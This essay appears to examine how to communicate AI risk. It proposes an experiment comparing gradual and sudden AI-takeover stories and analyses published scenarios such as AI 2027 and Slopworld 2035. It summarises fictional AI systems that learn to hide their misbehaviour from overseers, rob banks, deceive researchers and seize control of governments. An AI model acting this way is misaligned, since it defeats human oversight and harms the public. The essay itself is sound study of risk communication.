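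The August participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and several episodes of *Star Trek*. The script included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have prompted these references. The participants evidently still took the danger seriously, so a researcher who counted every mention of a film as mockery would overestimate how much mockery there was.

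Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or what the dial scores were. Between July and August it changed several parts of the script at once, taking out the executives, adding the break-in, admitting the likeness to science fiction and replacing the line about becoming dumber. The break-in is the most likely reason for the improvement, but a proper test would have changed one thing at a time and randomly assigned participants to scripts.

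### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read either a gradual failure story or a sudden takeover story. Some have come close. The Oxford experiment on fear and hope varied the emotion of an article, and Hoes and Gilardi varied whether headlines were about catastrophe or present harms. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes a survey that randomly gave 111 AI experts one of four texts, including a vivid scenario set in the near future and an ordinary news article as a baseline. Only about 28 experts received each text, and experts may react differently from the public.

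*Study Report*, by Travis M. and published by Clearer Thinking, describes a survey from October 2025 in which 403 ordinary Americans rated their concern about 16 problems with AI. These included both the "ceding of more and more control to AIs" by humans and superintelligence. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most, and lost jobs came fourth. Ceding control and superintelligence ranked lower, although people were on average at least somewhat concerned about each. The high ranking of authoritarian control suggests that people readily fear losing power through institutions when they can picture a ruler taking it.

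Participants in this survey read definitions and descriptions rather than stories. Those who were more worried about one danger also tended to be more worried about the others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, and a single general level of worry accounted for about half of the variation in answers. Someone uneasy about AI is therefore likely to say they are worried about almost any danger on a list. If researchers asked readers of a gradual story how worried they were about losing control, many could give a high number without having understood the story.

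### Four versions of one story

A better experiment would randomly give each participant one of four stories, set in the same country and as alike as possible in length and tone.

| Version | How people lose control | Whether they can get it back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Firms and ministries hand over decisions one by one | No, because institutions no longer need them |
| Sudden | AI systems seize power within a few weeks | No, because the AI systems prevent it |
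| Combined | Firms and ministries hand over decisions, then AI systems seize power during a crisis | No, because the AI systems prevent it |
| Ordinary harm | Firms and ministries hand over the same decisions as in the gradual version | Yes, a new government takes them back over several years |

The gradual, sudden and combined versions should share an ending in which people survive but permanently lose their say over the future. Sudden stories usually end in extinction, but if only the sudden version did, researchers couldn't tell whether readers were reacting to the speed of events or to everyone dying. People should also lose control in the same year in all three versions. Otherwise the sudden version might seem more urgent just because it happened sooner. A later experiment could vary the endings and dates.

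The ordinary-harm version helps researchers check whether readers mistake the gradual story for one about ordinary technology harms. Suppose researchers ask what the government should do, and 55 percent of readers suggest retraining workers or making appeals easier, whether they read the ordinary-harm version or the gradual one. Then the gradual version's claim that the loss is permanent has apparently made no difference to what readers want.

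*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* shows that such matching is practical. It reports a study led by Tabi Ward, in which researchers wrote pairs of short stories about dangers such as deepfakes and chemical weapons. One story in each pair followed a single victim and the other gave statistics. The researchers drafted the stories with an AI model, then edited them to keep everything else alike. Each of the 1,794 participants read one story. All the stories raised concern, but those about a victim raised it more, apparently because people found them more vivid. The most compelling story, and the only one set in a hypothetical future, was about someone killed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. The study measured concern, though, and one reader of the results objected that this is a good measure only if people have also understood something true.

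Each version needs several texts, preferably by different writers. The poor therapist message shows how much one text can distort a result, and Powdthavee and colleagues list using a single set of climate scenarios as a limitation of their trial. Suppose the share of readers who find a story ridiculous typically varies by 5 percentage points between stories of the same kind. With one text of each kind, the choice of texts alone would typically shift the difference between gradual and sudden stories by 5 × √2, or about 7 points. Using four texts of each kind would reduce this shift to about 3.5 points, but recruiting more readers for the same texts would not reduce it.

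A fifth group should read an unrelated article, so that researchers can tell whether any of the stories had an effect. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes experiments that tested messages about bias in AI on 7,867 American adults. The control group in those experiments read nothing before answering the questions. An unrelated article would be better because everyone would spend the same effort on reading. FrameWorks Institute also took three steps worth copying. It kept each message on the screen for at least 30 seconds, put the questions in random order and removed anyone who finished in less than a third of the median time.

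Researchers running this experiment should not exclude people who fail a comprehension test. Hou and colleagues used this common safeguard, which makes sense for a study of attitudes, but here many of those who failed would be people who had missed the claim of permanence. Excluding them would hide the problem the experiment is meant to measure. Researchers should instead check attention with an unimportant detail, such as the name of the city.

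### Measuring mockery, urgency and understanding separately

Researchers should first ask participants to react to the story in their own words, before other questions can influence their answers. Two people who don't know which story each participant read can then decide whether each answer is mocking, and compare their decisions. They should count a mention of *The Terminator* as mockery only if the participant uses it to dismiss the story. A second question could ask whether participants would be embarrassed to share the story under their own name, because someone may take a danger seriously and still fear that others will laugh.

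To measure urgency, researchers could ask participants to rank AI among other political problems and say when governments would have to act to prevent the outcome. They should also give participants a chance to act, such as by donating part of their payment to a charity or writing to a representative. Powdthavee and colleagues' letters increased empathy without clearly increasing donations, so researchers can't infer action from strong feelings.

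Researchers could measure classification with the three-part check on where the story ends, why people couldn't reverse it and what anyone should do now. Respondents should again answer in their own words, because a multiple-choice option such as "humans permanently lose control" reveals the claim to someone who missed it.

A week later, participants should retell the story as they would to a friend. Coders would note whether each retelling still includes the permanent loss and the reason for it. Researchers could then pass some of the retellings to new participants and ask them to do the same, which would show how quickly these details disappear as a story spreads. People who drop out during the week may differ from those who return, so researchers should report the number of dropouts for each version.

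Combining these measures into one score for persuasiveness would be a mistake. Suppose that of 100 people who read the gradual story, 10 find it ridiculous and another 50 take it for an ordinary complaint. Of 100 who read the sudden story, 40 find it ridiculous and another 10 misunderstand it. A researcher who measured only ridicule would recommend the gradual story, even though only 40 people understood it and took it seriously, compared with 50 for the sudden one. Some of those people might still feel no urgency, so urgency needs its own measure.

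The same experiment could test Rethink Priorities' suggestion that comparing AI with threats such as pandemics might stop people from mistaking the warning for one about lost jobs, but might also cause a backlash. Half the readers of each version would see an extra sentence making that comparison. Researchers could then estimate the sentence's average effect across the versions without recruiting more people.

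### How many people it would take

Suppose that 50 percent of people misclassify one version and 55 percent misclassify another. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, which is called 80 percent power, and accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of people needed for each version is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

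where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. With 0.50 and 0.55, this is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or 1,560. A slightly more exact formula gives 1,565, so about 1,570 people per version is a sensible target. To detect a difference between 50 and 60 percent, about 390 would be enough.

These numbers account for chance differences in which people end up in each group, but not in which texts the writers produce. They also apply to a single comparison. Four stories make six pairs, so three measures give 18 comparisons. Even if the stories had identical effects, testing each comparison at the 5 percent level would produce about one false alarm on average. The researchers should therefore publish a plan in advance that names the comparison they care about most, such as how many people misclassify the gradual version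 versus the sudden one, and treat unexpected results in the other comparisons as ideas for another study.

Testing four stories and an unrelated article would require 7,850 people, almost exactly as many as FrameWorks Institute recruited for its three experiments. If a quarter of participants didn't return for the retelling, the researchers would have to start with about 10,500. FrameWorks Institute paid people $2.50 for a short online pilot survey. Paying that much for each visit would cost about $46,000, before the recruitment company's fees and the cost of coding the answers. The Future of Life Institute had planned to spend more than twice as much on content creators in one month.

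## Writing a slow story that is concrete and hard to misread

A gradual failure story needs enough detail for people to picture what happens, but each invented detail gives critics something to dispute and listeners something to remember instead of the main claim. Three published stories handle this problem differently, and the reactions to them are useful to anyone writing another.

### Three published attempts

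Holden Karnofsky published *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* on the blog Cold Takes in January 2023. He wanted the story to be "concrete and visualizable", and accepted that its details were very unlikely to match the future. The story gives no dates and follows no particular company.

The story begins with customer service systems that sometimes give callers false information or insult them. Companies train the systems to behave better, complaints fall, and some people conclude that the market has solved the safety problem. Later AI systems do scientific research and look for ways to make money, and a few of them fake data or steal from bank accounts. Companies again train away the bad behaviour they detect, but this mostly teaches the systems not to get caught.

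The best part is an argument between two people at an AI company. One wants to build a model ten times larger and has a chart showing dangerous incidents becoming rare. The other replies that smarter systems may be hiding the incidents better, and proposes lobbying for regulation, tighter security and more spending on safety research. The first rejects every proposal because a rival company or country would get ahead. Neither is stupid or wicked, so a reader can see how sensible people might keep doing something that frightens them.

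Karnofsky is much vaguer about why nobody can stop the process later. By then AI systems at a bank have helped another AI rob it, and people around the world want a halt. "Anyway, it's just too late," Karnofsky writes, because AI improves and spreads faster than anyone can investigate each incident. AI systems end up running companies and countries, and people either die out or live under AI control. Karnofsky then offers remedies that match the steps of the story. For example, common safety standards would weaken the excuse that a less careful rival will get ahead.

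*Slopworld 2035*, by the blogger titotal, starts with a single building. A company called Vastum buys an architecture firm, replaces 99 percent of the architects with a chatbot, and lets a developer named Thom design a block of flats by talking to it. The chatbot never tells Thom that an idea is bad. The design leaves out the boiler room, so a ground-floor flat has to be converted into one at great expense. The basement is in the wrong place for the pipes, and the flats grow black mould. Thom still makes more money than he would have with human architects, because Vastum charges so little.

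Vastum and its competitors then do the same to medicine, teaching and town planning. Planes crash after airports lay off most of their air traffic controllers, and power cuts become common. Finally an AI warning system mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

The building is an excellent opening because it shows who profits, who suffers, and why the person who could refuse has no reason to. The story also doesn't depend on a superhuman AI with secret aims. But it assumes that AI remains worse than the experts it replaces, which has become less plausible since it was written. titotal answers that the danger remains as long as people's confidence in AI grows faster than its abilities. The ending is a larger weakness for anyone who wants to describe a permanent loss of control. AI destroys civilisation but doesn't keep control of it, because the survivors of the war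 have to think for themselves again.

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) invented far more detail in *AI 2027*. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from over 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story has an American company called OpenBrain, a Chinese rival called DeepCent, and figures for computing power, revenue and electricity use. During 2027, AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at every mental task. When researchers find signs that the AI is deceiving them, a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In the ending where it decides not to, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, while people survive in the other.

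*AI 2027* moves much faster than a gradual failure story, though governments in it willingly hand over a lot of power. Its techniques are still worth studying. In Daniel Filan's podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team feared that a single ending would make them seem too sure of it. They also tried to write a happier ending in which people had plenty of time to make AI safe, but could not find a realistic way for governments to allow it. When a writer can't make a rescue believable, the reason may be the danger itself or the limits of the writer's imagination.

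### What readers and critics attacked

Discussion of *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* on the forum LessWrong began with details. One reader saw no reason to give a trading program the ability to hack banks, since a company could build one program to predict prices and another to place orders, and neither could steal anything. Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT was already a coding assistant, a therapist and a storyteller, although each user needed only one of these. Karnofsky added that separate programs with independent checks would be slower and more complicated than giving a capable AI instructions and access to a computer, so companies would be tempted to skip the checks.

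The reader then asked for a task in which AI could do damage for months without anyone noticing. Karnofsky compared the AI systems to programmers who cut corners and officials who secretly plot a coup. The reader answered that a hidden bug is very different from a plot, because a plotter has to understand who is watching and what to conceal. The details had led a sceptic to argue about whether ordinary training could produce such an ability, which is central to Karnofsky's case. Another reader liked the specific scenario and said it made Karnofsky's overall outlook easier to grasp.

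The most disputed detail of *AI 2027* was the year in its title. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes The Guardian and other outlets for implying that the team had been confident about 2027. Inc reported in a headline that an expert had predicted the end of humanity that year, though nobody in the story dies of the AI's attack until 2030. The team had meant that 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match people at nearly all mental work. When the scenario came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, thought there was an even chance that this would happen by 2028.

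The most likely year in a forecast can still be unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 10 percent chance, 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 a 15 percent chance and 2029 a 10 percent chance, and spreads the remaining 45 percent thinly over later years. 2027 is the most likely year, but it has an 80 percent chance of being wrong, and the total doesn't pass 50 percent until 2029. Most of this detail won't fit in a headline. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the start that the team kept the year partly because changing it "would be annoying", and suggested treating the story as a fast scenario, near the 80th percentile for speed. In November 2025 the team added a correction to the scenario's introduction.

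By January 2026, Kokotajlo's even-odds date had moved to the end of 2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the team's timelines later shortened slightly. Revising a forecast is good practice, but each revision lets newspapers report that doomsday has moved.

Some critics did engage with the argument. titotal rejects the idea that a very good AI programmer could improve itself into a superintelligence, a step on which the plot of *AI 2027* depends. The columnist Ross Douthat was less sceptical. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), he doubted the speed more than the eventual outcome. Even a brilliant machine would need land and supply chains for its robot factories, which he guessed would take five to ten years. Even a very vivid story may hold a reader's attention for only an evening. The scenario gave Douthat about two hours of dark thoughts before his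 attention turned to tariffs, the choice of a new pope and the demands of children.

Diehl's *AI Slopocalypse 2027* parodies the details of *AI 2027*. It keeps the dated headings and the arms race but turns OpenBrain into OpenSlop and DeepCent into DeepDrivel, which compete to flood the internet with worthless videos. Chinese officials discuss blockading an art website. The jokes don't show that powerful AI would be safe, but they make the original's confident, number-filled style hard to take seriously. Diehl also parodies gradual failure, describing a slow decline in which AI marks homework that other AI has written, and test scores, a proxy for learning, rise as children stop learning to read.

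The attention was still mostly favourable. Lifland recalled that even some people who disagreed with the scenario thought it worth reading. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* recommended the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convert the reader. A writer who wants people to read a story in only one of these ways has to make that clear in the story itself.

### Six choices for the writer

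A story needs someone to follow. A person harmed by an automated decision wins sympathy quickly, but listeners may want justice for that person and forget about everyone else's future. An all-seeing narrator, as in *AI 2027*, can explain what is happening to whole countries but may leave the audience with nobody to care about. An official who works in one institution for decades is a good compromise. She can approve the handover to AI for decent reasons, meet the people it affects, and be there when somebody tries to reverse it. Her work is less gripping than a victim's story, so a 30-second video may still have to use the victim.

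Dates make a danger feel closer and let readers check the writer's record, but they go out of date. A slow story can show the pace of change without dates by letting a character age. She might be 35 when her office buys its first AI system and 70 when voters try to take decisions back from AI. This loses the pressure of a deadline. A campaign that needs a deadline can name the year by which governments should act, and defend that choice separately, instead of predicting the year of the catastrophe.

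The choice of institution affects whom listeners blame. An insurer makes competition easy to show, but many people already dislike insurers and will assume that greed explains the plot. A police force can show reported crime falling while streets become more dangerous, but listeners may start arguing about the police. A benefits office makes no profit and has an obvious duty to people, so its failure is harder to blame on bad motives. No single office can explain a permanent loss, though, because the national government can step in if a city loses control of its benefits system. The story therefore has to show the same change happening at the national level and in other countries.

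The point of no return should come before the visible disaster. Lifland places it in late 2027 in the racing ending of *AI 2027*, more than two years before the deaths, and life looks fine for most people in between. The gap can be much longer in a gradual story, which is one reason the danger is hard to notice. Listeners can't notice the point of no return either if nothing visible marks it, so the simplest solution is to show people trying and failing to reverse the handover, then explain when they could still have succeeded. A writer can open with the failed attempt so that someone who hears only the first minute still hears about it.

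An ending with a sudden breakdown is easier to remember than one in which people go on living with less and less say, but it can suggest the wrong remedy. Someone who finishes *Slopworld 2035* might reasonably want to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, which would prevent the war but leave Vastum in charge. A breakdown suits a writer who believes, as Christiano does, that systems seeking influence would eventually cause one. Other writers can test the ending by removing the middle of the story. If the balloons could have started the war without any architects losing their jobs, the slow part hasn't caused the ending.

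Starting from a real event helps people take the rest seriously, as Engagious found when it replaced executives' warnings with the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in is also a reply to the LessWrong reader who thought nobody would give hacking skills to an AI that didn't need them. But it involves AI systems acting against people's orders, so listeners may expect a takeover. A slow story needs to start from an event in which an institution gave up some of its contact with people.

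titotal's notes contain two candidates. A healthcare program in the United States used past spending as a proxy for sickness, and so identified less than half as many Black patients for extra care as it should have. This explains proxies very well, but researchers found the fault, so it also suggests that such faults get found. The other candidate is a British government plan to have AI read and summarise what the public writes in official consultations. Nothing has to go wrong there for a citizen to wonder who is listening. The writer should still admit that ministers could go back to reading the replies tomorrow, and that the story is about how they might lose any reason to.

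### One story in three versions

Suppose a campaigner wants to describe a city agency that hands its benefit decisions to AI. The abstract version might read like this.

> As public agencies hand benefit decisions to AI systems, they become less able to exercise human judgement. Institutions that no longer depend on people's participation have less incentive to serve people's interests, and society may permanently lose the ability to correct them.

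This version covers everything important, including the permanence and the reason for it. But it gives listeners nobody to picture, and they would struggle to repeat it an hour later, so the campaigner tries again.

> Carl Dunning drove a bus for 22 years, until his back gave out. The city's new software rejects his disability claim in four seconds. When he rings to complain, a cheerful voice tells him his case is closed. The caseworker who used to help people like Carl lost her job last spring, along with 300 others. Carl sells his car, then falls behind on the rent. The company that makes the software has just announced record profits, and 40 more cities have signed up.

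This version is much easier to remember, but nearly everyone will remember it as a story about bad software. Carl's problem is a wrong decision, which an appeal could fix. The record profits give readers a villain. The caseworkers' jobs get more space than the future, and the last sentence makes the problem larger but not permanent. The third version keeps Carl but changes almost everything else.

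> Joan Pruitt runs the city's benefits office. Her new AI system pays Carl Dunning, a bus driver with a bad back, the day after he applies. It makes fewer mistakes than her staff did, so when they retire she doesn't replace them. Courts, tax offices and police forces do the same in every large country. In time AI does nearly all the work, and governments live on taxes from the companies that own it. When Joan was young, the government tried to cut benefits, but drivers and nurses went on strike and it gave in within a week. When she is 70, it cuts them again. This time the drivers and nurses have no jobs to walk out of. The government doesn't need their taxes, and the machines that police their protests never refuse an order. Voters choose a party that promises to put people back in charge, and the government ignores the result. Joan could train new caseworkers in two years, but nobody in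 power has a reason to ask her. Her grandchildren, and their grandchildren, will live on whatever the government chooses to give them. People could have prevented this while governments still needed them. Countries could have agreed to keep trained people in charge of benefits, courts and police, with the right to refuse orders, so that no country gained by replacing everyone.

The software in the story now works, so the problem can't be solved by repairing it. Joan replaces Carl as the main character because she can see both the first handover and the failed attempt to undo it. The story no longer includes the software company, which was the easiest party to blame.

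The contrast between the two rounds of cuts is the main way the story explains the problem. Both governments want to cut benefits, but only the first one needs the people who object. Without the strike, a listener could conclude that the country had just elected worse politicians. The line about Joan being able to train new caseworkers in two years keeps listeners from thinking the problem is that people have forgotten how to do the work. The remedy therefore keeps governments dependent on people, and it covers many countries because a country acting alone could fall behind. In the three-part check, someone who heard the second version would probably ask for better appeals, while someone who heard the third could answer all three questions.

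The third version has drawbacks. It is more than twice as long as the second, and less sad. It also goes from one benefits office to a world run by AI in two sentences, and a sceptic will attack that jump. A campaigner with more time should use it to explain that step, perhaps by showing a country that tries to keep its staff and what happens to its economy. One with no more time should at least say "if this happened everywhere". Nobody has tested any of these versions, and listeners may misread the third in unexpected ways.

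### How such a story goes wrong

A writer can spot the most common problems in a draft by reading it to a few people who don't work on AI and listening to what they argue about.

| What goes wrong | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| An invented detail becomes the target | People argue about a date, a name or a gadget | Cut it if the plot works without it, or say that it is a guess |
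| The villain returns as a greedy company | People want a fine, a boycott or a new boss | Have a well-meaning public body take the same step |
| Listeners remember only the job losses | Their retelling stops before anyone tries to reverse the handover | Put the failed attempt first, and use jobs to explain lost bargaining power |
| The ending seems unearned | People ask "why didn't they just switch it off?" | Show someone trying the obvious remedy, and why it fails |

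Some criticisms of details deserve a proper answer. Delaying the events of *AI 2027* by a year would hardly affect its argument. Douthat's doubt about how fast the factories could be built matters more, because if building them took ten years, people would have that long to change their minds. Speed matters in a slow story too, so a writer who cuts every figure to avoid criticism may remove what a serious reader needs to judge the story.

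A greedy company is hard to remove from a story once the plot depends on it. titotal noted that the bosses in *Slopworld 2035* might look like cartoon villains, but said most of them sincerely believed in what they were doing. By then Vastum, a company in the story, had secretly hired underpaid workers in India to correct its chatbot, and readers are likely to judge it by that.

The most damaging failure is an ending the story hasn't justified, because the ending makes the extraordinary claim that control is gone. Karnofsky's "it's just too late" may be true, but readers have to take it on trust. Those who doubt it need to see a capable person try something sensible, with public support and enough time, and to understand why it no longer works. Adding more disasters won't help, because these readers will only wonder why so many disasters haven't provoked a response.
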